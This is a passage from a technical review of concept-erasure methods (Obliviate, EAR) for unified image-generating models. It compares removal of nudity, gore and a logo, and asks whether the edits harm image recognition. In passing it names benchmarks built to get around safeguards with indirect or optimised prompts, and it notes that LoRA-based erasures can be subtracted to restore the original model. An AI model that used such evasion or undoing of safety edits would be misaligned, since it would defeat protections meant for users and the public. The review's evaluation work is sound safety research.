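The lettering becomes very unlikely, and plain red hardly changes because the prompt made no difference to its score. On a patch of table behind the can, the prompt would barely change any of the scores, so the target would almost equal the original prediction and the model would have little to learn. With the shared picture, the formula therefore changes the target mainly in patches where the concept matters, without the threshold that EAR uses to try to find them.

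The second change is to train on every token of the picture at once. A transformer given the whole sequence can compute predictions for all positions in one pass, so this adds little computation. When Shakibania and colleagues updated Liquid on isolated tokens, even with a shared picture, the logo was still there after 40 steps. When they used the full sequence, it began to disappear within 20.

Finally, they replaced the usual training loss. Cross-entropy would pick one target token per position and train the model to produce it. But many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, since dozens of codes might make an acceptable bit of bare metal, and insisting on one of them distorts the picture. Obliviate instead compares whole probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

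L = (1/N) Σ KL(p_target,k ‖ p_edited,k), summed over all N positions

Switching from cross-entropy to KL when erasing nudity from Liquid cut the final FID from 23.24 to 15.41. Detection results improved on three of four tests and got slightly worse on the fourth, so the main benefit was to image quality.

### What Obliviate removed

Shakibania and colleagues used LoRA to edit three models, Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. Liquid extends Google's Gemma language model with Chameleon's image codes and uses one transformer for both understanding and generating images. Emu3-Gen is a version of the unified model Emu3 that its developers specialised for generating images, so we can learn little about recognition from it. LoRA adds small matrices that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

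The table gives detection rates before and after erasure, in percent. Of the nudity benchmarks, I2P uses prompts from real users, and T2I-RiskyPrompt uses human-checked prompts. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are designed to get around safeguards with indirect or optimised prompts.

| Concept and test | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 91.58 → 3.15 | 82.10 → 11.57 | 55.79 → 1.05 |
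| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 20.30 → 2.80 | 23.80 → 1.30 | 18.70 → 1.00 |
| Nudity, I2P | 17.83 → 5.26 | 7.73 → 1.18 | 14.39 → 5.15 |
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 45.82 → 3.73 | 45.91 → 4.97 | 62.08 → 18.11 |
| Coca-Cola logo | 94.60 → 5.22 | 98.74 → 4.14 | 87.77 → 0.18 |
| Gore | 87.65 → 39.06 | 86.94 → 56.78 | 94.74 → 77.83 |

The Ring-A-Bell figures are the most striking but rest on few pictures. They are all multiples of 1/95, so the test probably has 95 prompts, in which case 3.15% is three pictures and the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The Coca-Cola test is larger, with 556 prompts. Three open models that can read images, deciding by majority vote, found a logo in only one of the edited Janus-Pro's pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used as a second judge, found six, which hardly changes the conclusion.

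Image quality held up better than with EAR. After the nudity erasure, FID was essentially unchanged on Janus-Pro (12.39 before, 12.31 after) and rose from 14.24 to 15.41 on Liquid and from 12.14 to 15.33 on Emu3-Gen. On Emu3-Gen, doubling the guidance strength η from 1 to 2 cut the Ring-A-Bell rate from 11.57% to 5.26% but raised FID to 25.62. On Janus-Pro, increasing η eventually stopped helping. The T2I-RiskyPrompt rate was 33.48% at η = 1, 18.11% at η = 10 and 20.43% at η = 12.

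Erasure barely reduced gore in Janus-Pro's images, even at η = 12, the strongest guidance in the study. Shakibania and colleagues attribute the success with Coca-Cola to the logo's small, distinctive pattern, which gore lacks. The classifier may also account for part of the difference, because it flags bloody or otherwise inappropriate images and might still count a horror scene as a failure after the blood is removed. Even so, Janus-Pro could clearly still generate gore.

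### The retest of EAR

Shakibania and colleagues also ran EAR on Janus-Pro. For nudity, they used the edited model that Fan and colleagues had released. It did about as well as Obliviate on MMA-Diffusion (0.80% against 1.00%) but worse on the other three tests, including Ring-A-Bell (11.58% against 1.05%). Its FID was 31.63, compared with 12.31 for Obliviate. Its pictures for ordinary prompts had become less varied and matched the original model's less well.

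For the other two concepts, they trained new versions with EAR's official code, but these reduced the detection rate only from 94.74% to 88.06% for gore and from 87.77% to 85.61% for Coca-Cola.

The nudity comparison is solid, since Fan and colleagues trained that model themselves. The Coca-Cola comparison is weaker evidence, because EAR depends on a window length that Fan and colleagues had to find for each concept, and a rival group had less reason to search for it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) list unfair comparisons as a main pitfall in evaluating unlearning for models that read images, and they trace the problem to researchers applying the same training settings to different methods. Shakibania and colleagues did not retest churches, where EAR had one of its better results.

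### Did the concept go, or only its name?

As the earlier discussion of probability explained, an edit may remove a concept or only cut the link to its name. The direct way to tell which has happened is to count how often the concept still appears in images generated from neutral prompts. Both studies generate many images from general prompts to compute FID, but neither reports that count. Obliviate's experiments provide some indirect evidence.

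One competing method is plain fine-tuning. Shakibania and colleagues inserted the concept's name at random places in 1,000 ordinary prompts and trained the model to draw what it would have drawn without the insertion, in effect teaching it to ignore the name. On Liquid, this cut Coca-Cola detection from 94.60% to 14.21% with no loss of image quality, but nudity on Ring-A-Bell stayed at 45.26%. So a model can do well on a test that always names the concept just by learning to ignore the name. Every prompt in the original Coca-Cola benchmark contains the brand's name, as do the published examples of the 500 added prompts.

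The choice of erasure prompt mattered just as much. For the results above, Shakibania and colleagues erased "Coca-Cola logo". When they instead erased a description of it, flowing white handwritten letters on a red background, Emu3-Gen still drew the logo for 91.19% of the test prompts, compared with 4.14% after erasing the name. On Liquid the figures were 54.50% and 5.22%. Erasing the description evidently did little to change what the model draws for the name. Perhaps the name and the description activate different routes to the same picture. A simpler explanation is that the description never produced a proper Coca-Cola logo, so the training had nothing relevant to suppress. The study does not include the reverse experiment, asking for the description after erasing the name, which would be a better test of lasting removal. In *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, erased concepts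 often reappeared when prompts described them implicitly.

The nudity results are better evidence of removal. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use indirect or optimised prompts, and nudity detection still fell to between 1% and 12% on all three models. The training prompt was a list of related terms, which may have helped the edit generalise. On Emu3-Gen, the average detection rate over the four tests was 27.78% after erasing the single word "nudity" and 4.76% after erasing the longer list. But these benchmarks use fixed prompts. Shakibania and colleagues leave testing attacks that adapt to the edited model to future work, and they do not report trying to retrain the concept.

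Erasing several concepts at once worked less well. Shakibania and colleagues erased ImageNet classes from Janus-Pro, including the tench (a fish), the French horn, the garbage truck and the parachute, and merged the LoRA matrices. The average detection rate was 0% with one or two classes erased, but rose to 12.20% with three, 25.05% with four and 47.56% with five. The most likely explanation is that the added matrices interfere with one another, so the model's underlying ability to draw the erased classes partly returns. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who can separate out the added matrices can subtract them and recover the original model.

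### Which of the edited weights also read images

EAR and Obliviate both change weights that Janus-Pro uses to understand images. EAR updates the first five layers of the backbone, which process every photograph and question. Obliviate changes weights throughout the backbone. It doesn't change the SigLIP encoder, the adaptor behind it or the text output layer, but the backbone connects these parts. In Liquid, the edit covers nearly all of the single transformer that handles both understanding and generation.

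An edit may still leave Janus-Pro's recognition of photographs intact, because both methods train only on requests to generate images and the model processes photographs through a separate encoder.

Still, the order in which the model processes a request gives some reason to worry that erasure also affects text answers, especially with EAR. Janus-Pro's backbone works from left to right, so it processes the word "church" before it reaches the marker that starts a picture. Training could meet its target by changing how the first layers encode "church", so that later layers process it as if it were "meadow". That change would also affect answers to text questions such as "What does a church look like?" Training could instead change only the processing at image-token positions, which would leave text answers alone. Both changes would lower the detection rate, and neither study has measurements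 that distinguish them.

If the first explanation is right, erasing "church" should make the model worse at answering a yes-or-no question about whether a photograph shows a church, because it has to process the word in the question. It might do better when asked to describe the photograph, since the word then appears only in the answer. Verbal knowledge would be more vulnerable than recognition, because a text question gives the model only words to work from.

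### The POPE result

The only figures on image reading come from Obliviate's experiment with several ImageNet classes. The experiment used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether certain objects are in photographs, which is mainly meant to detect when models report objects that aren't there. The original Janus-Pro scored 87.83. The edited versions, including those with several merged edits, scored between 87.48 and 87.62.

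At least in this model, edits throughout the shared backbone had almost no effect on general image understanding, even when they reduced generation of the target class to zero. General image generation suffered more. The score on GenEval, which tests whether a model can generate the objects and arrangements a prompt asks for, fell from 79.38 to around 75.

But POPE does not test recognition of the erased classes. Its standard questions cover 80 everyday object categories, which include trucks but not tench, French horns or parachutes, so a model could lose all ability to recognise a tench and keep its full score. Shakibania and colleagues present POPE as a check on general usefulness, which is a fair use of it, but they report scores only for erasing these object classes from Janus-Pro. They report none for erasing nudity, gore or Coca-Cola, or for Liquid, which couples image understanding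 and generation more tightly.

Obliviate's appendices don't test whether the edited model still recognizes the erased concept either. Shakibania and colleagues did ask outside models "Can you see the Coca-Cola logo in this image?", but they did so to judge the generated pictures. Asking the edited Janus-Pro the same question about photographs of real cans would have tested recognition directly. The main text of EAR reports no test of image understanding, either in general or of the erased concept, even though Fan and colleagues argue that understanding and generation share the backbone they edit.

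A proper test should use new photographs, because Chew and colleagues warn that evaluations without held-out examples can mistake forgetting particular training pictures for forgetting a concept. The form of the question also matters. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught BAGEL the names of invented objects and found that a model could often pick the right name from four options when it could not produce the name without them. An edited model might likewise pass a multiple-choice test on Coca-Cola but fail to name the brand when given no options, or not mention it when describing a photograph.

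### Other unified models

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) covers a wider range of unified models, including the Janus series, Emu3, VILA-U and OmniMamba. Its method, Safe-CodeBook, targets seven categories of harmful content, such as sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it is closer to a general safety measure than to erasing one concept. The paper uses outside classifiers to check the generated images and MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, to test whether the model can still reason. Like POPE, MMMU is too general to show whether the model still recognises the targeted content.

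If the method changes only the codebook, as its name suggests, its effect on image understanding should depend on the model's design. Janus uses SigLIP to understand images and the codebook only to generate them, so erasure would not affect its recognition. In a model like Chameleon, which uses the same codes for both tasks, erasure could also impair recognition.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published erasure experiment on BAGEL, Show-o or Emu3's successor Emu3.5, and no study of any unified model that measures recognition of the erased concept itself. BAGEL would suit such a study particularly well. Editing only its generation expert cannot affect how it answers questions about photographs, so the only uncertainty would be whether churches disappear from its generated images while the understanding expert still processes the word as before. Editing only the understanding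 expert would change weights that both tasks use. Comparing the two edits at the same detection rate would show how much recognition is lost when erasure requires changing shared weights.

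## Training and probing experiments on how much the two abilities share

Without a direct test of recognition after erasure, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one ability and check the other for damage, or compare the network's internal features when it interprets images and when it generates them. These experiments show where the two abilities overlap, and therefore which weights an engineer could change with the least risk to recognition. But most of them involve teaching a model something new, and erasing a concept it can already draw and recognise, such as churches, may do different damage.

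### Teaching Janus-Pro a new style

In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on one ability at a time and tested the others. They used LoRA, as Obliviate does, and in practice their training changed only the shared backbone. They trained on two drawing styles (anime and black-and-white line sketches) and three kinds of text (poetry, medical abstracts and Welsh). They looked for material that the model handled poorly, because training it on something it could already do would barely change the weights and so could do little damage.

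A single round of training did almost no harm to the model's image understanding. After the model learned the anime style, at any of six LoRA sizes, its accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions about photographs was 87.8% to 88.1%, compared with 87.7% before. Its score on MME, a broader test of image understanding, was 1777 to 1796, compared with 1785 before. Learning Welsh also left POPE accuracy unchanged, although the model's perplexity on Welsh text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) fell from 40.7 to 9.6.

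Three of the strongest training settings may have slightly reduced the model's image understanding. The largest drop came after training on line sketches, when the MME score fell to 1713. Smaller drops followed two of the poetry runs, one without the usual penalty for straying from the original model's predictions and one with unusually large LoRA matrices. All three are close to the test's sampling error, and the researchers did each run only once, so the drops are at most weak evidence of a real decline.

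These results agree with the Obliviate experiment in which POPE scores hardly changed after several edits to Janus-Pro's backbone. They also show that the weights had changed by 0.6% to 1.9% of their overall size, enough to visibly alter the drawing style.

Training the model on Welsh text barely improved the images it generated from Welsh prompts. Colasurdo and colleagues found that the score for how well the images matched the intended content rose only from 10.7 to 11.1, while English prompts scored about 26. The training data was Welsh encyclopedia articles, with no images or instructions to draw, so this is weak evidence about a concept that the model could once draw. But it does suggest that learning a word from text is not enough for a model to draw what the word means.

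### A second and third round of training

The results change when training happens in successive rounds. Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same LoRA matrices on medical abstracts, then on the anime style, then on Welsh. The table gives results on a smaller set of questions, so the scores differ slightly from those above. Lower perplexity is better.

| After training on | Perplexity, medical text | Perplexity, general English | POPE | MME |
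|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 | 13.71 | 87.5% | 1130 |
| Medical abstracts | 8.67 | 11.87 | 86.8% | 1123 |
| Anime style | 13,513 | 1,950 | 81.9% | 968 |
| Welsh | 10.91 | 12.37 | 87.3% | 1136 |

The anime training, which had been harmless on the original model, now ruined the model's text output and somewhat weakened its image understanding. In the opposite order (Welsh, anime, medicine), the second round again ruined the text output. The model produced only whitespace for an English prompt but still generated images in the new style. This time, POPE and MME scores hardly changed.

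The last row of the table is the most useful for testing an erased model. Welsh articles contain no photographs, so training on them cannot have taught the model to recognise objects, yet POPE accuracy returned to its original level. The ability to recognise objects must have survived the second round, and the damage was probably in turning visual information into a "yes" or "no". An edited model that fails to name a church might likewise still recognise one, which a short round of training on unrelated text could help test.

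Colasurdo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training loss. When the model is trained to draw, the loss depends only on the predicted image tokens, so nothing keeps the text predictions from changing. They repeated the anime round of the second sequence with an added penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model's and the original model's next-word predictions on ordinary English text. Perplexity on general English ended at 13.53, compared with 229.8 without the penalty, and the model learned the style just as well. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and the model learned much less of the style.

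An eraser could add the same kind of penalty for recognition:

L = L_erase + λ · KL(p_edited(answer | photo, question) ‖ p_original(answer | photo, question))

L_erase is the loss of whatever erasure method is in use, and λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the edited model to the original model's answers. The photographs would need to include churches. The penalty suits this purpose because it preserves the original model's abilities, which included recognising churches. In Colasurdo and colleagues' test, it did not fully protect Welsh, in which the original model had little ability. They tried the penalty only in the sequence where POPE and MME scores had not fallen, so it has not yet been shown to protect image understanding.

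The sequence also resembles how a company might erase one artist this month and another the next. In its test with several concepts, Obliviate trained separate LoRA matrices and merged them, which avoided this problem but weakened the erasures.

### Four models with different amounts of sharing

Wang and colleagues ranked unified models by how tightly understanding and generating images share parameters, then trained four of them in both directions: Chameleon, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and OmniDiffusion. OmniDiffusion shares its backbone as fully as Chameleon but generates images by filling in masked image tokens over several passes.

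Each model learned to draw 19 new subjects one after another, using 6 to 10 pictures of each. It also learned seven image-understanding tasks, including questions about medical images, satellite photographs and driving scenes. The table gives changes in image understanding in percentage points, and changes in drawing in points on a 100-point scale of how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Model | Image understanding, after learning to draw new subjects | Ordinary drawing, after learning to read | Drawing newly learned subjects, after learning to read |
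|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −3.6 | −5.8 | −16.5 |
| OmniDiffusion | −2.4 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Janus-Pro | About 0 | Within 0.2 | −4.5 |
| BAGEL | 0 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.3 |

Models that shared more did suffer more damage, in both directions. In the first three models, the drawing updates were of similar size and all in the shared backbone, so the placement of the LoRA matrices does not explain the order. But the models also differ in other ways, and with only four of them it is hard to separate the effect of sharing from the effects of those differences. Chameleon was the weakest at reading images among the three that this report has described (37.6% on MMBench before any training, against 84.8% for Janus-Pro), and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of steps separately for each model.

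Janus-Pro uses its whole transformer for both understanding and generating images, as Chameleon does. But it encodes the images it interprets differently from those it generates, so training can change how the transformer handles one kind and leave the other largely unaffected. Chameleon and Liquid lack this separation, which would make Liquid riskier to edit than Janus-Pro. Obliviate tested image understanding only on Janus-Pro.

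Even for Janus-Pro, the change of "about 0" is an average that includes a 2.0-point rise in accuracy on medical questions and a 2.4-point fall on driving scenes. An erasure could similarly damage recognition of one concept without changing the average.

### Why erasing may do different damage

A little calculus shows why these results might not carry over to erasure. If an edit changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ, the model's loss on a recognition task changes by approximately

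ΔL ≈ ∇L(θ) · Δθ

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, a large edit at right angles to it leaves the loss unchanged, so a small edit along it can do more harm. Colasurdo and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they compared five training losses. General English got slightly worse only after training with the loss that changed the weights least (0.60%), while another loss changed them by 1.14% with no measurable harm.

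An anime style has little to do with whether a photograph contains a church, so the two directions are probably close to perpendicular. But erasing the ability to draw churches targets the same concept that the model has to recognize, so any harm would fall on questions about churches and similar buildings.

*Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) analyses the gradients of the two training objectives on shared attention weights. It finds that the objectives interfere at the level of whole tasks but can complement each other at the level of individual tokens. To reduce the interference, it gives the two tasks partly separate feed-forward layers. The analysis covers image understanding and generation in general, so the overlap for a single concept is still unmeasured. For a concept such as churches, an engineer could measure it before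 editing the model by computing the angle between the gradient of the erasure loss and that of the loss on questions about churches.

Erasing a concept may change a model less than teaching it a new one. EAR used 50 training steps per concept, whereas Wang and colleagues used 1,000 steps to teach Janus-Pro each new subject.

Models also forget newly learned abilities more easily than old ones. By the time the four models had learned all 19 subjects, their scores for drawing the first one had fallen by 84% to 90%, but their general drawing had barely suffered. So the fact that a model easily forgets a recently learned pet doesn't show that it will forget churches, which it has seen in many captioned pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first forget what post-training added. Erasure is also a form of post-training, so further training on something harmless might undo it, though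 none of these experiments tested that.

The training study closest to erasure is *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which removes a concept from the training for one task and tests whether the model learns it from the other. Colour and shape did not transfer in either direction. Spatial relations, size and number transferred from understanding to generation, but in the other direction number transferred only slightly and the other two hardly at all.

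This result bears on whether intact recognition would restore a model's ability to generate an erased concept. A church consists of shapes and their arrangement. If the result extends from simple attributes to whole objects, a model that had learned to recognise steeples but never to draw them would not draw them unaided, though it might place one correctly once it could draw the shape. A model with an erased concept differs because it once learned to draw the shapes and may still retain that knowledge.

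### Layer by layer

In a model such as Janus-Pro, an engineer has to decide which layers of the shared backbone to edit. In *UniFork*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely image features match text features at each layer. They had a model generate images for 500 prompts and averaged each image's features at a given layer. They then checked whether images whose features were close neighbours also had prompts that were close neighbours. To measure the same thing for image understanding, they gave the images back to the model and asked for captions.

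In models built only to generate images, the match with text rises through the early layers and falls in the later ones, presumably because the later layers work on fine visual detail. In models built only to understand images, it keeps rising through the last layer. The pattern held for a second set of 500 prompts that were more than four times as long.

This suggests editing the later layers, where the two tasks need different things. EAR instead updates the first five layers, where both tasks relate images to words. Colasurdo and colleagues' measurements also fit, since anime training changed the last layer of Janus-Pro's backbone the most, while Welsh training caused an unusually large change in the first layer.

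But editing only the later layers, even if it is safe, may not be effective. The earlier layers have already related the drawing to the prompt by the time it reaches the later ones, which would have to learn to ignore a church that the model still represents. EAR's developers reported no version that edited only late layers.

Some models may have no safe layers to edit. Li and colleagues also tested the base version of Emu3, which uses one transformer and one kind of image token for both tasks. Its two curves rose and then fell, almost coinciding. After separate fine-tuning for each task, the reading version's curve again rose all the way. The base version's similar curves give an engineer no reason to prefer one layer over another, though they don't prove that both tasks use the same weights. Nobody has published the corresponding curves for Janus-Pro.

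Li and colleagues then built a small model whose first half serves both tasks and whose second half has a separate copy for each. It scored 0.33 on the image-generation benchmark GenEval, compared with 0.28 for a fully shared version and 0.36 for a version trained only to generate images. The split model also did slightly better than the fully shared one on all three tests of image understanding.

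In the last stage of training, the shared half of the layers was frozen and each branch was trained alone. An erasure method could likewise train only the image-generation branch, which would leave answers about photographs unchanged. It is an open question whether changing only half of the layers would be enough to remove a concept such as churches.

### Shared and separate weights from the same starting point

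Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of sharing with the effects of different data and model sizes. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, avoided much of this problem by building three designs from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model. None of the designs uses a ready-made image encoder or tokenizer, so the models' image abilities come from the experiment's own training.

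The first design sends everything through the same weights. The second gives all image tokens their own branch, for both understanding and generation. The third gives a separate branch only to images being generated and keeps input images in the language branch with the text, much as BAGEL does. For the first two designs, the researchers also trained some versions only on understanding and others only on generation.

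| Design | Training | Reading text and charts in images | Visual and spatial questions | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | One task | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All weights shared | Both tasks | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Own branch for all images | One task | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Own branch for all images | Both tasks | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
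| Own branch for drawings only | Both tasks | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

GenEval2 tests whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv3 estimates how much people would like it. When the two tasks shared all weights, training on both improved image understanding but worsened generation, mostly in how good the images looked. When all images had their own branch, training on both improved generation but worsened understanding. Wu and colleagues think the task that better suits the shared weights comes to dominate them.

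The third design avoided both losses, but its separate weights may not be the only reason. It also had the advantage of an added exercise in reconstructing partly hidden images, which made up a fifth of its training mixture.

The second design separates images from text, but it uses the same image branch for generating and understanding images. An engineer who edited only that branch to erase a concept would therefore also change the weights that process input photographs.

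Wu and colleagues also froze the fully shared models and tested how much information their image features held at each layer. Learning to generate images as well as understand them had improved the features for recognising objects, outlining them and judging depth, most clearly in the early and middle layers. This doesn't show that removing the ability to generate one concept would undo the improvement, but it is another reason to be careful with the early layers of a fully shared model.

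The benefit was clearer for closely matched tasks. A model trained both to write an icon's code from its picture and to draw the icon from its code beat models trained in only one direction. The score for drawing from code rose from 80.21 to 86.52, and the score for writing code rose from 80.64 to 81.70. The two tasks evidently use some of the same knowledge. If the same is true of drawing a church and recognising one, an edit that alters this shared knowledge would harm both abilities.

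### Would freezing BAGEL's understanding expert be enough?

Freezing the understanding expert would ordinarily protect recognition. Wang and colleagues updated only the generation expert's attention weights to change how BAGEL draws, and every image-understanding score stayed exactly the same, as the model's design implies.

The guarantee may not extend to conversations that mix image understanding and generation. When BAGEL edits a picture, it passes the source through both encoders, and the text it writes afterwards might depend on information that the generation expert has processed. A developer who wants BAGEL to check the images it generates should also test recognition in these mixed conversations.

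Whether such an edit would remove churches is less certain. The results for the 19 new subjects are some evidence that it could. As BAGEL learned the later subjects, its score for drawing the first fell from 0.81 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score for visual quality fell less, from 0.86 to 0.49. So changes to the generation expert alone can stop the model from drawing a particular subject while leaving its pictures recognisable as pictures. But BAGEL had learned that subject only in the generation expert. It learned about churches in both experts, and the understanding expert would still pass information about them to the generation expert with every prompt.

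Pruning experiments suggest that erasure should target the generation expert, although careless edits there are likely to spoil unrelated images. *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) removes parts of such models without retraining them and measures the loss in performance. The understanding component tolerates considerable pruning, especially when the task is image generation, while the generation components deteriorate sharply even under moderate pruning. Image generation therefore depends more heavily on the generation components.

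Editing the understanding expert looks less attractive because it could harm recognition, and general changes to this expert hardly affect drawing, as the table of four models showed. The one small exception came when Wang and colleagues represented a new subject with a learned prompt and left BAGEL's weights unchanged. Training the understanding expert afterwards made the drawn subject slightly less like the original. They suggest this happened because the understanding expert processes the prompt. If so, a targeted edit there could in principle change what BAGEL draws.

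### Using image codes for recognition

Recognition and drawing can also become linked after a model is built. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the image features that six unified models use for recognition with those on the drawing side. The study used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as an object's colour or position. Each pair also had a control picture, which changed the brightness or contrast by an equal amount but kept the content the same. The study counted a response as strong if the change in detail moved the features more than twice as much as the control did.

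On average, only the drawing-side features responded strongly in 28.2% of pairs, and only the reading-side features did in 2.5%. The drawing-side share was higher for every model and every kind of change, though the two were close in BAGEL when the number of objects changed (9.0% and 7.1%).

The features come mostly from the image autoencoder or tokenizer, before the transformer processes them, although the title suggests that the image-generating part of the model holds knowledge that the rest lacks. For BAGEL, the features are the compressed image that the generation expert works on, and for Janus-Pro they are the codebook entries. A strong response means that a detail has survived compression, but not that the model has identified it as a steeple. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the generation expert can recognise a church.

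Ru and colleagues then trained models to use these features when answering questions. At each layer, the models could pick out relevant details from a compressed version of the drawing-side features as they processed text. BAGEL's accuracy on VStar-Bench, which tests small details, rose to 47.1%, compared with 39.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Janus-Pro improved from 33.5% to 38.7%.

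A model with this addition would need different precautions during erasure. Editing BAGEL's generation expert would still be safe, because the features come from the separate autoencoder. Changing Janus-Pro's codebook could harm recognition, although it doesn't in the standard model.

### Drawing from the model's text processing

The previous section left open whether EAR changes how Janus-Pro encodes the word "church" or only how it generates images. V-Lens, a method from *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026), could help settle this. It takes the vector that a unified model computes for a word at some layer, puts it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing", and has the model generate an image.

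Vectors at different layers have different averages and spreads, so the method first adjusts them. Let h be the vector taken from layer ℓ, and R the layer at which it goes into the new prompt. The inserted vector is

v = μ_R + s_R · D(h − μ_ℓ) / ‖D(h − μ_ℓ)‖

Using this formula requires no training. In it, μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average vectors at layers ℓ and R, D rescales each coordinate to its normal spread at layer R, and s_R is the usual distance from the average at layer R.

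Braun and colleagues chose R as the latest layer at which the model drew common objects most reliably. This was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL, 8 of 30 in Janus-Pro, 6 of 28 in Liquid and 27 of 28 in Show-o2, and every model drew all 12 test objects correctly. In Janus-Pro, the remaining layers can therefore turn a vector inserted at layer 8 into the right picture, even if the first eight layers never processed the object's name in that prompt.

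The concept does not have to be named. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answer "Africa" without writing "elephant". When Braun and colleagues generated images from the vector for "animal", the images showed elephants. Across 16 questions of this kind, the method recovered the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time in all five models tested, counting only questions that a model answered correctly without naming the object. A stricter test paired descriptions that end in the same word and required both pictures to be right. Show-o2 passed 8 of 30 pairs, and BAGEL passed 2, which is no better than chance. At least some models therefore form a drawable version of a concept from its description, and editing only the name would not block this.

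Training through pictures can also change what a model writes. Braun and colleagues took short stories, such as one in which white bread goes into a toaster, and adjusted the text layers until the vector for "bread" produced a picture of brown toast. The share of these stories for which Show-o2 gave a correct written answer rose from 36.3% to 49.6%. After training on wrong pictures, it was 34.6%. In HunyuanImage-3.0, another unified model, the share rose from 40.0% to 50.8%, but wrong pictures raised it almost as much, to 47.5%, so the content of the pictures may not have mattered there. Both models were also scored on the same stories used in training. Still, the Show-o2 result shows that a loss computed only on pictures can change written answers when it changes how the model encodes a word. An erasure that changes the encoding of "church" could therefore also change what the model writes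 about churches.

Copying the vector for "church" between the original Janus-Pro and a version edited with EAR would show which kind of change the erasure made. In the first test, an engineer would insert the original model's vector at layer 8 of the edited model. EAR changes only the first five layers, so if the edited model then drew churches, the edit would have cut the link from the word to the ability to draw them without removing that ability. In the second test, the engineer would insert the edited model's vector into the original. If the original then drew a meadow instead of a church, the edit would have changed what "church" means inside the model, and the edited model's answers to text questions about churches would be at risk too.

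A transplant that produced no church would be harder to interpret. The first five layers also process the image tokens, so the edit might be disrupting image generation there. Braun and colleagues also caution that a vector can contain a concept even when the model fails to draw it.

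## Experiments in which one ability is lost and another remains

No one has yet run those transplant tests on an edited model. The next best evidence comes from models in which one ability works and a closely related one does not. Some unified models can draw things that they cannot describe in words. Some models that read images but don't generate them have stopped identifying a concept in photographs but still answer text questions about it. So a model can have one of drawing, recognition and verbal knowledge and lack another. No one in these studies tried to remove drawing and keep recognition, so the results make that separation plausible but do not demonstrate it.

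### Drawing a poster without being able to describe it

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, had ChatGPT-5 draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe the same posters in words. The drawings were close to exact copies, but the descriptions were full of mistakes. For the second Harry Potter film, the model described Harry with a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix.

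To score the results, the researchers had another AI model compare each drawing and each description with the original and list the details that mattered. They merged these details into one checklist per poster and corrected it by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the items and the drawings about 6%.

The checklist is somewhat unfair to the descriptions. Whenever an answer contained an invented character, the checklist gained an item stating that the character was absent, and only descriptions contained invented characters. Removing these items barely changes the comparison. In the grading run for which the researchers give full counts, the descriptions got 43 of the remaining 122 items wrong (35%) and the drawings got 6 wrong (5%).

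A bigger limitation is that the result rests on one product, ChatGPT as it was in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok could not reproduce the posters, so there was no accurate drawing to compare with a description. If ChatGPT stores the posters in a separate image model, that would explain why the language model can't describe them. Aerni and colleagues think that text and images share a representation, partly because ChatGPT can edit pictures accurately over several messages, but outsiders can't check this.

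### Teaching open models new faces and new words

Aerni and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon. They fine-tuned only the language model backbone, so everything the models learned was stored in weights that also produce text.

The first set of training images had 600 portraits of invented, named people, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. After training, both models could draw a person with mostly correct features from the name alone. They answered multiple-choice questions about the same features correctly about a third as often, barely better than guessing (about 20%).

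The second set had 840 simple images that combined a shape, a colour, a pattern and a position, with a made-up word for each shape, colour, pattern and position. After training on 80% of the combinations, the models also drew the rest accurately, so they had learned how to draw what each word stood for and had not just memorised whole images. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but when asked which position a word stood for, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

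Damage to the models' general language ability does not explain this. Janus-Pro scored 0.449 on a short test of general knowledge before training, 0.467 after the portrait training and 0.445 after the shape training. Harmon's results are weaker evidence because it often gave no usable answer and the researchers left those cases out.

The more likely explanation is that training only required the model to produce pictures. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail when asked about B, which is called the reversal curse, and Aerni and colleagues suspect a similar cause here. Web pages usually show a poster next to the film's title, but few describe the poster in detail. Janus-Pro had the opposite gap in the Welsh experiment described earlier, where it learned words from text but could not draw what they meant.

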